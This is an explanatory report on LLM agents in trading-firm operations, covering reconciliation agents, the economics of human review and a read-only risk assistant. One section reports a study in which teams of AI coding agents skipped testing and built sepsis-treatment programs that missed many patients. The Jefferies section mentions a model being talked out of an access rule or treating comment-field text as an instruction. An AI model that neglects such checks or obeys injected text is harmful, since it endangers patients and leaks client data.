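# LLM agents in trading-firm operations: risk reporting, orders, compliance monitoring and configuration

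## What a trading firm's operations staff do and what an agent adds

A trading firm's operations staff turn agreed trades into completed ones. They record what the traders bought and sold, confirm the details with the other side, make sure the securities and money arrive, and investigate anything that doesn't match. They work alongside a risk department, which measures how much the firm could lose, a compliance department, which watches for breaches of rules, and the engineers who keep the systems running. Firms often group these jobs by their distance from trading. The front office trades, the middle office checks and books the trades, and the back office settles and pays.

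Much of this work consists of looking something up in several systems and deciding what a difference between them means. Firms have begun to give parts of it to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has asked its members what they are doing with agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, describes a move "from conceptual discussion into early practical deployment".

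### One trade, from order to settlement

Suppose that on a Tuesday an asset manager asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares of a company listed in New York, at no more than $50 a share. The broker's order management system, the software that records, checks, routes and tracks orders, runs the order through pre-trade controls. These automatic checks can block an order before it reaches a market, and they should block one for ten million shares. The execution system splits the order and sends the pieces to exchanges in FIX, the standard message format for orders. The exchanges report two executions, 6,000 shares at $49.98 and 4,000 at $50.00, for a total of $499,880.

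The broker then books both executions in its position records, and every later figure for profit, exposure or cash is calculated from those entries. The asset manager allocates the shares, say 7,000 to one fund and 3,000 to another. The broker sends a confirmation, and the manager, or the custodian bank that holds the funds' securities, affirms that the details are right. These steps have to happen quickly because a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, cut the standard settlement time from two business days to one in 2024. The rule, SEC (2023), also requires brokers to have agreements or procedures designed to finish allocation, confirmation and affirmation by the end of the trade date. When the SEC adopted it, only about 68% of trades completed these steps by then.

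Meanwhile the exchange has reported the trade to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* explains that NSCC, which DTCC owns, steps in between buyer and seller and completes the trade if either of them fails. On Wednesday the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a sister company that holds the shares electronically, moves them from the selling firm's account to NSCC's and then to the buying firm's, while the firms' banks move the money. Throughout, operations staff compare two records of the same trades, positions or cash, which is called reconciliation. A difference between the records is called a break, and someone has to explain and correct it.

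| Function | System | Usual team |
|---|---|---|
| Order management | Order management system | Trading desk and its support staff |
| Execution | Execution system, exchange connections | Traders |
| Booking | Trade capture and position records | Desk operations or middle office |
| Confirmation | Matching service shared with the customer and custodian | Middle office |
| Reconciliation | Reconciliation software | Operations |
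| Settlement | Settlement system linked to NSCC and DTC | Back office |
| Risk | Software that revalues positions and compares them with limits | Risk department |
| Compliance | Surveillance software | Compliance department |
| Technical support | Monitoring, software release and configuration tools | Engineers |

In the last row, configuration means the settings that determine how running software behaves, such as limits and routes. The boundaries between teams vary between firms. In Optiver's job advertisement *Operations Analyst*, one person handles capture, confirmation, clearing and settlement, and also repairs erroneous or unmatched trades.

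### Three kinds of firm

Optiver is a proprietary trading firm, which means it trades with its own money for its own profit. It has no customers, so it doesn't need to divide a purchase of 10,000 shares among funds, but it must still check that its records match those of outside parties. Jane Street, another proprietary firm, describes the job in its posting *Senior Trading Desk Operations Engineer (OCaml Experience)*. The engineer makes sure that trades are booked correctly and settled, and deals with clearing firms, trading counterparties and prime brokers (the banks that finance trading firms and hold their assets).

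A broker-dealer, in US law, is a business that trades securities for customers or for itself. It registers with the SEC and, in nearly every case, joins FINRA. Many broker-dealers do only part of the work in the table. Of the roughly 3,500 that filed reports at the end of 2021, the SEC counted 1,114 that only introduce customers and leave clearing to another firm. The category overlaps with the previous one because many proprietary firms register as broker-dealers. According to the law firm Katten, about 64 firms, including proprietary traders and options market makers, had used an old exclusion to stay out of FINRA. The SEC abolished that exclusion, with a compliance date of 6 September 2024, so FINRA's rules now apply to firms that have no customers.

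A bank's trading division also answers to bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve has a separate manual for examining trading activities, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tells the largest of them how to organise their risk management. A control that a bank describes in public may therefore exist because a supervisor demanded it, and a proprietary firm may not have the same one.

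### The agent loop and the tool call

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing a step, calling a software tool and reading the result until it finishes the task. The developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a shorter definition, "models using tools in a loop", from a speaker at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Take the trade above, and suppose that on Tuesday evening the order management system shows 10,000 shares bought while the customer's position record shows 6,000. An analyst asks an agent to find out why. The model receives the request together with a list of available tools, and its first output is a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. With an invented tool and order number, the core of it might look like this:

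```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_executions",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4471"}}}
```

The software queries the order system and returns the two executions. The model's next call searches the position records for 4,000 shares at $50.00 and finds them under another customer's account. A third call fetches the booking entry, which contains a mistyped account number, and the agent reports this to the analyst. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and if the second call had found nothing, the model would have had to look somewhere else.

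The request follows the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for exposing data sources and functions to agents as tools. A firm can wrap its position database once, and any agent that follows the standard can call it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released a new version in July. The new version puts the tool's name in the header of each request, so a gateway between the agent and the firm's systems can allow every call to `get_executions` and refuse every call to `cancel_order`. The name doesn't include the size of an order, so a limit on size needs a separate check.

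The model's freedom to choose its steps also lets mistakes accumulate. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warns of compounding errors and recommends testing in isolated environments and setting stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of steps. If each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a twenty-step run is error-free only about 67% of the time. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because an agent can detect a bad result and try again. Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced clerk may know that a certain custodian always sends its Tuesday file late, but an agent can use that fact only if someone has written it down where a tool can find it.

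### Scripts and older automation

A fixed script could have found the same break by comparing the two systems every evening. It would have listed the 4,000 missing shares at almost no cost and worked the same way each time, but it would not have found the mistyped account number unless its author had foreseen that error. Robotic process automation (RPA), which banks adopted well before language models, uses a script to operate screens as a clerk would, opening a page, copying a field and pasting it into another system. The script tends to fail when the page changes.

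McKinsey's *Can agentic AI solve the “last-mile” automation challenge for CIB?* identifies this rigidity as the reason for RPA's poor record in capital markets, where cases differ, requirements change and "automation quickly turns into maintenance overhead". McKinsey expects agents to do better, but the only measured gain it cites from capital markets came from automating repetitive steps, not from agents. That automation raised productivity by roughly 40% in a large bank's instrument data operations.

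*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script and an agent built to fetch breast-scan reports from the same laboratory website for a Brazilian medical practice. Both ran on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.9% of the documents and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model much weaker than those of late 2026, so the accuracy gap may have closed. The costs cover computing and model calls but not a programmer's time to repair the script when the website changes, which is where an agent should save money. That omission probably explains why the experiment found the agent more expensive, while Ruppert describes agents as potentially cheaper than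 traditional automation.

It is sensible for a trading firm to let a script make the nightly comparison and to call an agent for the breaks that the script cannot explain. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established automation platforms now include blocks that call an agent from inside a fixed process. In another job advertisement, *Operations Specialist*, Jane Street seeks someone who can judge whether a spreadsheet, a script or AI suits the problem.

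### Read, propose and act

The damage an agent can do depends on what its tools permit, and it helps to separate three levels of authority.

At the **read** level, the agent only looks things up, such as when it traces the 4,000 shares or tells a risk manager how much of one company's stock the firm holds. At the **propose** level, it drafts a change for a person to approve, such as a corrected booking or a decision to close a surveillance alert (a flag that an order, trade or message may breach a rule). At the **act** level, it makes the change itself, such as when it cancels an order, raises a trading limit, or writes to a custodian about a late delivery. *Agentic AI in Capital Markets*, from the technology vendor WWT, already promotes agents for that last task. Permission to act needs to name the particular action, because a wrongly raised limit can be ruinous, while an unnecessary email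 to a custodian is a nuisance.

Even reading carries some risk. An agent may disclose confidential positions, and a risk manager who receives a wrong figure may trade on it.

An approval gate separates proposing an action from taking it, because the software will not proceed until an authorised person agrees. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not supply one by default. Its specification says that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call, which is a recommendation, and leaves the design to whoever builds the application. The July version does allow a tool to respond to a request by requiring further input, such as a confirmation. The calling program then repeats the request with the answer attached. The firm still has to make sure that the answer comes from a person and not from the agent.

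### Why mistakes in production are hard to reverse

Production is the live environment, where software handles real orders, positions and payments. Engineers normally try a change first in a test environment, a copy of production where a mistake does little harm.

In production, an executed trade binds the firm. If the broker buys 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, it cannot hand back the other 90,000. Exchanges cancel trades only in narrow circumstances, and otherwise the broker must sell the surplus at whatever price it can get. If the price fell 1% from $50, the broker would lose $45,000 on the surplus. Clearing makes the purchase even harder to isolate. DTCC's *CNS*, a description of NSCC's settlement system, explains that NSCC guarantees a trade once it has validated it, and combines each member's trades in a security into a single daily position. If the broker also sold 7,000 of the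 same shares for other customers that day, a correct purchase of 10,000 would leave 3,000 to receive, and the original trade would no longer have a separate delivery that anyone could stop.

An analyst can correct a booking error in a minute, but other programs may already have used the wrong entry. Suppose a proprietary firm buys 10,000 shares and books them as a sale. Its records now show a short position of 10,000, so a hedging program that aims for a zero position buys 10,000 more. The firm holds 20,000 shares, worth about $1 million, while its risk report shows none. Correcting the entry fixes the report but doesn't reverse the second purchase.

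### The three lines of defence

Banks divide responsibility for catching such errors among three lines of defence. Under the OCC's guidelines for large banks, as summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these are front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. Front line units take risks and are accountable for them, risk management sets limits and challenges the front line units, and auditors test whether both have done their work. The guidelines generally apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt all but the largest banks.

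Operations and technology staff belong to the first line of defence, although they do not trade. Compliance may belong to the first or second line. The IIF (2020), a bankers' association, pointed out that a draft by the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, placed compliance in the first line, while US banks place it in the second, with the risk function. The Committee's current text (published by the BIS) also applies the three lines to technology risk, and under its principles, banks should assign roles among the lines whenever they make a change.

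An agent that investigates breaks is therefore part of the first line, and the head of operations is responsible for its mistakes, as for a clerk's. If the risk department then checks the agent's corrections with the same model and instructions, the second line loses much of its independence, because the check is likely to miss the same errors as the agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of agents that choose trades, argues that after a bad trade a firm's risk, compliance and audit staff must reconstruct what information the agent had, why it acted and whether it had authority to. A wrong correction to a booking raises the same questions, so staff need a tamper-resistant audit trail that contains each tool call, its result and the name of the person who approved the change.

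## Checking trades against records: Goldman Sachs's trade accounting agents

In February 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs announced that it was building agents for trade accounting, the work of recording trades and checking the records against outside ones. Anthropic engineers had worked inside the bank for six months by then, and the agents run on Anthropic's Claude models. The two companies are building similar agents for client onboarding, where staff check the identity and ownership of new customers.

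American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that the engineers began by spending time with the staff who do the work, watching how they used their computers and looking for bottlenecks. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, explained why the bank wants a language model when fixed rules already handle most transactions. A bank may process hundreds of millions a day, he said, and if even 1% don't fit the rules, thousands of exceptions remain. (One percent of 100 million is a million, so the share that reaches a person must be far below 1%.) Argenti expects rules and Claude together to get "really close to 100%".

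In this design, the rule system processes whatever fits its rules, and Claude receives the rest. Claude reads documents, extracts names and amounts, decides whether it needs another document, and proposes a result for a person to review. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that the accounting system remains the authoritative record and that Claude works in a layer around it.

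Everything above describes plans and design, and there is very little information on results. AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process heavy work* reported that such systems shortened trade reconciliation in tests on Claude Opus 4.6, but Goldman gave no specific figures. Argenti said the same staff could handle "five to ten times the cases", also without giving a measurement. As of early December 2026, Goldman had apparently not announced a launch of the trade accounting agents or any results from them.

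Argenti has since described a more ambitious aim. *Goldman's Marco Argenti* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Turin in October that the bank was rethinking whole processes so that large ones would run from end to end with no human step. Goldman is careful about access and keeps AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026), but the October aim would remove the human reviewer included in the February design. Whether a bank can do that depends on what the reviewer catches and how much catching it costs.

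### One break, step by step

The asset manager in the earlier example bought 10,000 shares for $499,880. The broker's ledger adds a commission of 2 cents a share, or $200, and shows $500,080 due. The customer's custodian bank has instructions to pay $499,980.

**Match.** Software compares the two records field by field and finds that only the amount differs. This step should stay deterministic, meaning the same records always give the same result. If a language model did the matching and skipped one row in ten thousand, no later step could find a break in that row.

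Scanned documents need preparation first. A-Team Insight's *Jefferies Streamlines OTC Derivatives Clearing with AWS for T+1 and More* describes a pipeline that the investment bank Jefferies used to automate this before agents were common. Software extracts the text of a confirmation and compares it with a stored list of fields using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. This is twice the number of features that two strings share, divided by the total number of features in both. If the features are pairs of adjacent letters, "notional" has seven and the misread "notionl" has six, with five in common, so the score is 10/13, or 0.77. The pipeline attaches a confidence value to each field, and a person checks the output. Jefferies reported that this cut processing time by 80–90%.

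**Classify.** The difference is $100, exactly 1 cent per share on 10,000 shares, and the price and quantity agree. A fixed rule can label this a commission break. The agent is useful at this step only for differences that no rule covers.

**Gather evidence.** The agent searches the sales desk's email and finds a message offering the customer 1 cent a share from the start of the month. It also fetches the customer's confirmation, which shows a commission of $100. A script could not easily find the message, because it might be in anyone's mailbox and in any wording. If the head of the desk refused the discount in a later message, the ledger is right, but an agent that stops searching too early would miss the refusal.

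**Propose.** The agent drafts an entry that reduces the commission to $100 and attaches both documents. A program then recalculates the amount ($499,880 plus $100 is $499,980) and compares it with the custodian's. Bandyopadhyay recommends such checks because a program can verify many trade accounting outputs against the ledger. But the recalculation proves only that the entry would close the break, and an entry that wrongly concedes to the customer would close it too.

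**Approve.** At the approval gate, someone with authority over commissions has to decide whether the discount was real. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of anchoring, where people agree more readily with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. Showing the reviewer the two records and the original emails before the agent's conclusion would help.

Ordinary software posts the correction. It first checks that the break is still open and that nobody has already posted the same correction, because a repeated request would otherwise reduce the commission to zero. After posting it, the software runs the match again.

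The agent may take dozens of steps before posting, but only the posting changes the books. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, of which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A firm can put its controls on the few steps that write and leave most of the reading unrestricted.

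### Duco, SmartStream and Standard Chartered

Duco, which sells reconciliation software, has agents in production at ten firms, according to A-Team Insight's *Duco's Post-Trade Agents Seen Substantially Reducing Reconciliation Times*, which also reports that the time to build a new reconciliation process has fallen from two days to four hours. Both figures come from Duco, and the second is for setting up a comparison between two sets of records, not for investigating a break. A-Team Insight traced the early evidence for the time saving to one client, whose 15-year-old Excel macro Duco's agent rebuilt in four hours. Duco declined to name the participating firms.

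Duco itself says that the agent ran for roughly twenty minutes of the four hours and that people spent the rest, over 90% of the time, on review. A faster agent would therefore save at most about twenty minutes more. FinTech Global's *Duco launches agentic operations platform for finance* notes that the agents work alongside Duco's existing deterministic matching, rules and audit functions.

In November 2026 Duco opened its platform to agents that its customers build themselves, through a Model Context Protocol server. These agents can find discrepancies, ask employees for decisions and make authorised amendments, which puts them at the act level, and the platform logs what they do. Business Quarter's *Duco connects external AI to financial operations* (2026) reports Duco's figure that clients in 12 trials spent on average 76% less time on manual reconciliation. That result comes from Duco's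 own workspace, and the company has published no separate figures for outside agents. The figure also doesn't show how many corrections were wrong.

SmartStream, a competitor, has previewed agents that investigate breaks. According to A-Team Insight's *SmartStream Introduces AI-Driven Smart Agents for Investigations to Automate Financial Reconciliations*, the agents follow the customer's written procedures, fetch missing information and record each action, while staff review and approve. The accompanying figure, that manual handling of exceptions takes up to 70% of effort in financial institutions, again comes from the vendor and measures the size of the problem, not a saving.

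Standard Chartered, a bank that also holds securities for other institutions, has published a workflow for a related task, answering a client who asks why a trade failed to settle (Song, 2026, *Agentic AI in Asset servicing*). A client service manager passes the question to a coordinating agent, which divides the work among three other agents. One retrieves the trade and interprets the reason for the failure, another looks for other trades at risk because they share a currency, settlement account or date with it, and the third drafts a reply. The manager edits the reply and sends it.

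Song presents this as an illustration and reports no results. Each agent works from the previous agent's output, so an early mistake carries through. If the first agent identifies a shortage of shares as the cause when the account number was wrong, the second searches for the wrong trades and the third writes a fluent explanation of the wrong cause. The workflow doesn't change any ledger, so the damage is limited to a misleading letter.

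An article in PostTrade 360 describes a more distant future in which operations teams approve the agents' proposals from one central place, instead of logging in to reconciliation software, and do little else.

### The arithmetic of review

If a firm has 1,000 breaks a day and an agent proposes the right correction for 98% of them, 20 proposals a day are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors stops 16, and the firm posts the other four. Over 250 working days, the firm posts 1,000 wrong entries, compared with 5,000 without review.

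Both percentages are assumptions, and the second is probably generous. Looking for 20 bad proposals among 1,000 resembles airport baggage screening, which psychologists have studied closely. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, because they become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches where targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within half an hour on a monotonous task. These were mostly visual tasks, and an accountant reading a proposal has more to reason with, so the numbers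 below only indicate how much fatigue could matter.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Wrong entries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% throughout | 16 | 4 |
| Starts at 80%, then detects 15% less | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Misses 40% | 12 | 8 |
| No review | 0 | 20 |

Errors are harder for a reviewer to notice when they are rarer, so a more accurate agent may not reduce the number that get through. At 1,000 proposals a day, improving the agent from 98% to 99% correct cuts the number of wrong proposals from 20 to 10. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% as a result, four wrong proposals still get through each day, the same number as before.

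Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read the usual list of steps. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In the visual search experiments, a burst of frequent targets with feedback was the only one of seven remedies that raised detection, though it also raised false alarms. A firm could imitate it by mixing known wrong proposals into the queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed. That would also measure the catch rate, which the firm otherwise has to guess.

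The average of four wrong entries a day is the same whether or not the errors are related, but the daily variation is different. If the 20 errors are unrelated and the reviewer misses each with a probability of 20%, the number missed has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so most days bring between two and six wrong entries. But an agent that misreads one customer's commission agreement will make the same mistake on every trade for that customer. In the extreme case, all 20 errors have one cause and the reviewer catches either all of them or none. The firm then posts 20 wrong entries on an average of one day in five and none on the other days. Those 20 errors are also in the same direction, so they add up, whereas unrelated errors would partly cancel.

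### When review is worth its cost

Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one proposal, *e* the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *L* the average extra loss when a wrong entry reaches the books. Reviewing one proposal prevents an expected loss of *e* × *c* × *L*, so review pays when

*L* > *r* / (*e* × *c*).

With three minutes per proposal and staff who cost $60 an hour, *r* is $3. At a 2% error rate and an 80% catch rate, the threshold is 3 / 0.016, or about $188. Reviewing everything takes 50 hours a day, the work of six or seven people. It costs $3,000 a day and stops 16 errors. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to 60%, the threshold rises to $250.

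Suppose an automated check first rejects half of the wrong proposals because their amounts don't add up. About 1% of the remaining proposals are then wrong, and a reviewer might catch only half of these because they look plausible. The threshold for human review is now about $600. Automated checks should therefore come first, and reviewers should spend their time on proposals where an error would be expensive.

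*L* is hard to estimate because it varies so much. A wrong entry that the next morning's reconciliation exposes may take a few minutes to fix. One that feeds a hedging program can leave the firm with a large position it doesn't know about. The $100 commission break above falls below the threshold, so on these figures it doesn't merit its own review. But the agent's reason for the correction was a new commission rate. If the customer makes 20 such trades a month, a wrongly accepted discount costs $24,000 a year. A person should therefore review the rate change once and let software apply it to the individual trades.

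Chris Churchman, who runs Goldman's client platform Marquee, made a harsher version of the cost argument in a podcast interview summarised by Wallstreetcn's *高盛的“AI实战”*. He argues that an answer with 90% of its facts right may be worthless, because the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong and has to check them all. This is true of a research answer that the user must verify by hand, but less so of a break, where a program can check the arithmetic and finding the right email took the most effort.

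Sending fewer requests to human reviewers can even make the result safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a budget that each approval request draws down, and finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. Above that rate, extra requests push reviewers towards approving everything.

The firm still needs to review some of the proposals that seem safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) tested a similar approach in a simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where AI flags suspicious cases and staff correct them. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, while combining this with ordinary review of other cases brought 25. The simulation also includes the cost of staff time spent on corrections that fail,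 and a firm's budget should too.

### How small errors accumulate

Wrong entries stay in the books until someone finds them. If four are added each trading day and later checks find 5% of those outstanding each day, the number outstanding levels off at 80, because the checks then find four a day. If later checks find nothing, the number reaches 1,000 in a year.

In July 2025, Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, tested how accurately language models do accounting over a long run. For its benchmark, AccountingBench, it gave the models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, had them close the books month by month, and compared their work with a certified accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's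 at the end of the first month. Their accuracy fell as the months went on.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the mechanism in general terms: an early mistake stays in the agent's working material, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. In bookkeeping, for example, an agent might book a $10,000 customer payment as a loan in January. In February the customer still appears to owe $10,000, so the agent writes the debt off. Each month's entries are consistent with the opening balances, but by March the books show a loan and a loss, neither of which is real. The earlier twenty-step estimate is too optimistic here, as is what *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the textbook picture, because the first error made the second one likely.

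The models in that test are now old. A newer benchmark, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), gave nine leading models 160 tasks in ten simulated companies, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt. The researchers ran every task eight times, and the most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 2.6% of tasks fully right all eight times. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. About seven in ten failures by the top three models were due to reasoning errors. For example, a model might find a discrepancy early on, then omit or contradict it in the final entry.

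These tasks are bigger than a single break, so the scores neither support nor refute an assumption that 98% of corrections are correct. Each task also starts from a fixed set of books, so APEX-Accounting measures consistency but not how errors accumulate from one task to the next.

Models do better on narrower tasks. Digits, which sells accounting software, had models and outsourced accountants categorize the same 2,000 transactions, and its *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the models did better. DualEntry, another vendor, tested 42 models on accounting tasks, and the best scored 84.2% overall, according to its *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). On this evidence a firm should give the agent one break at a time, start each case from the authoritative records, and keep the agent's earlier conclusions out of the next case unless a person has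 approved them.

### Whether a second agent is an independent check

A second agent is much cheaper than six reviewers and doesn't get tired. If it also caught 80% of errors, combining it with the human reviewer or another such agent would reduce 20 wrong entries a day to 0.8, provided the two checks missed errors independently.

But language models don't fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors coincide more when the models come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same set of roughly 1,000 items and measured a mean correlation between their errors of 0.391. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) independent judges, which here gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items,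 whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

In the reconciliation example, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss 4% if they were independent. With the same correlation of 0.391, they would both miss 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. Two wrong entries a day would then get through, half as many as with one checker but more than twice as many as if the two were independent. The correlation for trade breaks may differ, but choosing an unusual kind of checker does not guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making judgements and found that they, too, tended to be wrong in the same places.

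A second problem is how agents behave in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a software task among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets on the data, so the agents had to choose between them. Programs built by teams caught far fewer cases than those built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower.

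The researchers then tried three kinds of review: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They tested each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None reliably closed the gap between single agents and teams. Transcripts suggested diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data, less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often fixed the problem when they did discover it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender.

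A reconciliation team could fail in the same way. One agent might draft a correction and another confirm that it matches the attached email, without either checking why the same customer has produced 20 breaks since Monday. The most reliable arrangement that Srinivasan and colleagues tested combined a written statement of the whole system's safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for them and could change any part of the work. The equivalent here would be an agent responsible for the whole day's reconciliation, with a document that defines correct books and the power to hold back any entry. The experiment covered only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks with conflicting goals, so a firm would have to test the arrangement on its own breaks.

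Such a lead agent would notice more, but if it runs on the same model as the others, it still misreads the same things they do. Checks are more independent when they use different information, such as a program's recalculation of the amount, the custodian's own record, or a phone call to the salesperson who supposedly agreed to the discount.

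## Reporting risk from live positions: the Jefferies trade assistant

An agent that only reads data cannot post a wrong entry, but people trade on its answers. Suppose the agent tells a risk manager that the firm holds 70,000 shares of a company when it holds 40,000. If the manager decides to sell the whole position, the firm will sell 30,000 shares too many.

The investment bank Jefferies has put a read-only agent on its equities trading desks. Traders type a question and get an answer from live data. Previously, they had to ask a specialist for an analysis or wait days or weeks for the IT department to build a dashboard. *Building trade assistant* explains how the agent works. Sanjay Nagraj, who leads technology projects for those desks, wrote the article in 2026 with two employees of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which supplied much of the software.

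### Eight steps from question to chart

In one of Nagraj's examples, a trader types "Give me the sector breakdown for trading in the U.S." The design has eight numbered parts.

1. **Login.** The trader logs in to Global Flow Monitor, Jefferies' in-house reporting system, and types the question into a box there.
2. **Authentication.** A separate service checks that this trader may use the data.
3. **Session.** Another service keeps the earlier questions and answers, so that a follow-up such as "and yesterday?" makes sense.
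4. **Query agent.** The agent plans the work, obtains a database query and chooses where to run it.
5. **Model access.** Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting language models, connects the agent to Claude Sonnet.
6. **Schema store.** A searchable library holds descriptions of the database: its tables, what each column means, and patterns for typical queries.
7. **Query executor.** Ordinary software adds filters to the query and runs it.
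8. **Data stores.** The data sit in an in-memory database, in SQL databases and in files of FIX messages.

The agent first searches the schema store for descriptions of the relevant columns. Claude has never seen Jefferies' databases, so without these descriptions it would have to guess whether a column named `qty` counts shares or lots of 100. Claude uses them to write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The agent then picks the Model Context Protocol tool for the right data source, such as the in-memory database for a question about current positions or a historical store for one about the past year. Because each source has its own tool, Jefferies can add a source by adding a tool, without rebuilding the rest.

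The assistant uses the in-memory database because queries on the full dataset would take too long for a trader. A separate copy would also keep the assistant's queries off the database that the order system depends on, where one badly written query over millions of rows could slow down live orders.

### Why the filter sits outside the model

Each trader is allowed to see only some customers' trades. The query executor enforces this by applying a filter from the trader's login every time, whatever Claude has written, and a tester can check its code once. Jefferies could instead have instructed Claude to show each trader only the permitted rows. Claude would nearly always have complied, but even at 99.9% compliance, 10,000 questions a day would produce ten leaks. A trader might also argue Claude out of the rule, or Claude might mistake text in a comment field for an instruction.

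The way the executor adds the filter matters. Suppose Claude writes this query, with invented column names, for a trader who may see only desk NY1:

```
SELECT sector, SUM(quantity * price)
FROM trades
WHERE issuer_country = 'US' OR exchange_country = 'US'
GROUP BY sector
```

If the executor simply appended `AND desk = 'NY1'` to the condition, the filter would fail. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the desk restriction would apply only to the second half, and every desk's trades in US companies would come back. A safer executor replaces the table itself, so that the query never touches the other rows:

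```
FROM (SELECT * FROM trades WHERE desk = 'NY1') AS trades
```

Many databases can also enforce such a rule. Nagraj doesn't specify which method Jefferies uses. The FIX files need an equivalent restriction, because a filter on the trades table doesn't block access to a raw message that contains the same trade.

An access filter can produce misleading answers even when it works perfectly. If a trader with access to only three of four desks asks for the firm's total, the assistant will return the total for those three, with no error message. Each answer should therefore list the desks it covers.

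### Why separate software draws the charts

Claude chooses the type of chart, but a display library draws it from the rows the database returned. Nagraj presents this as a defence against hallucination (a model's tendency to produce plausible but false content). A model that drew the chart itself would have to copy each number into its output, and in a table of 200 rows it could drop a number or change a digit without anyone noticing.

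The protection begins only once the query has run, so a mistake in the query still reaches the chart. If a customer traded 10,000 shares of a bank at $50 and 1,000 shares of a software company at $500, each sector accounts for half of the value traded. But if the query adds up shares instead of dollars, the library would draw a pie chart with the bank at 91%.

### What Jefferies has not published

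Nagraj's article gives no error rate, number of users or share of queries that fail, and it doesn't mention testing the assistant on questions with known answers. It claims "measurable efficiency gains" without giving a measurement. ZenML's *AI-Powered Trade Assistant for Equities Trading Workflows* (2025), a summary of an earlier account, mentions a trial with 50 users and an 80% reduction in time spent, but that reduction doesn't show whether the assistant's answers were correct.

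Jefferies monitors the assistant and collects feedback from traders, who used it in ways the team hadn't expected. Traders can easily tell when the assistant can't handle a question, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong total, since they wouldn't have asked if they already knew it. To measure the error rate, the bank would need a few hundred real questions with answers worked out by people who know the data, and it would need to rerun the whole set whenever the model or the schema descriptions change.

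### From answers to a daily risk report

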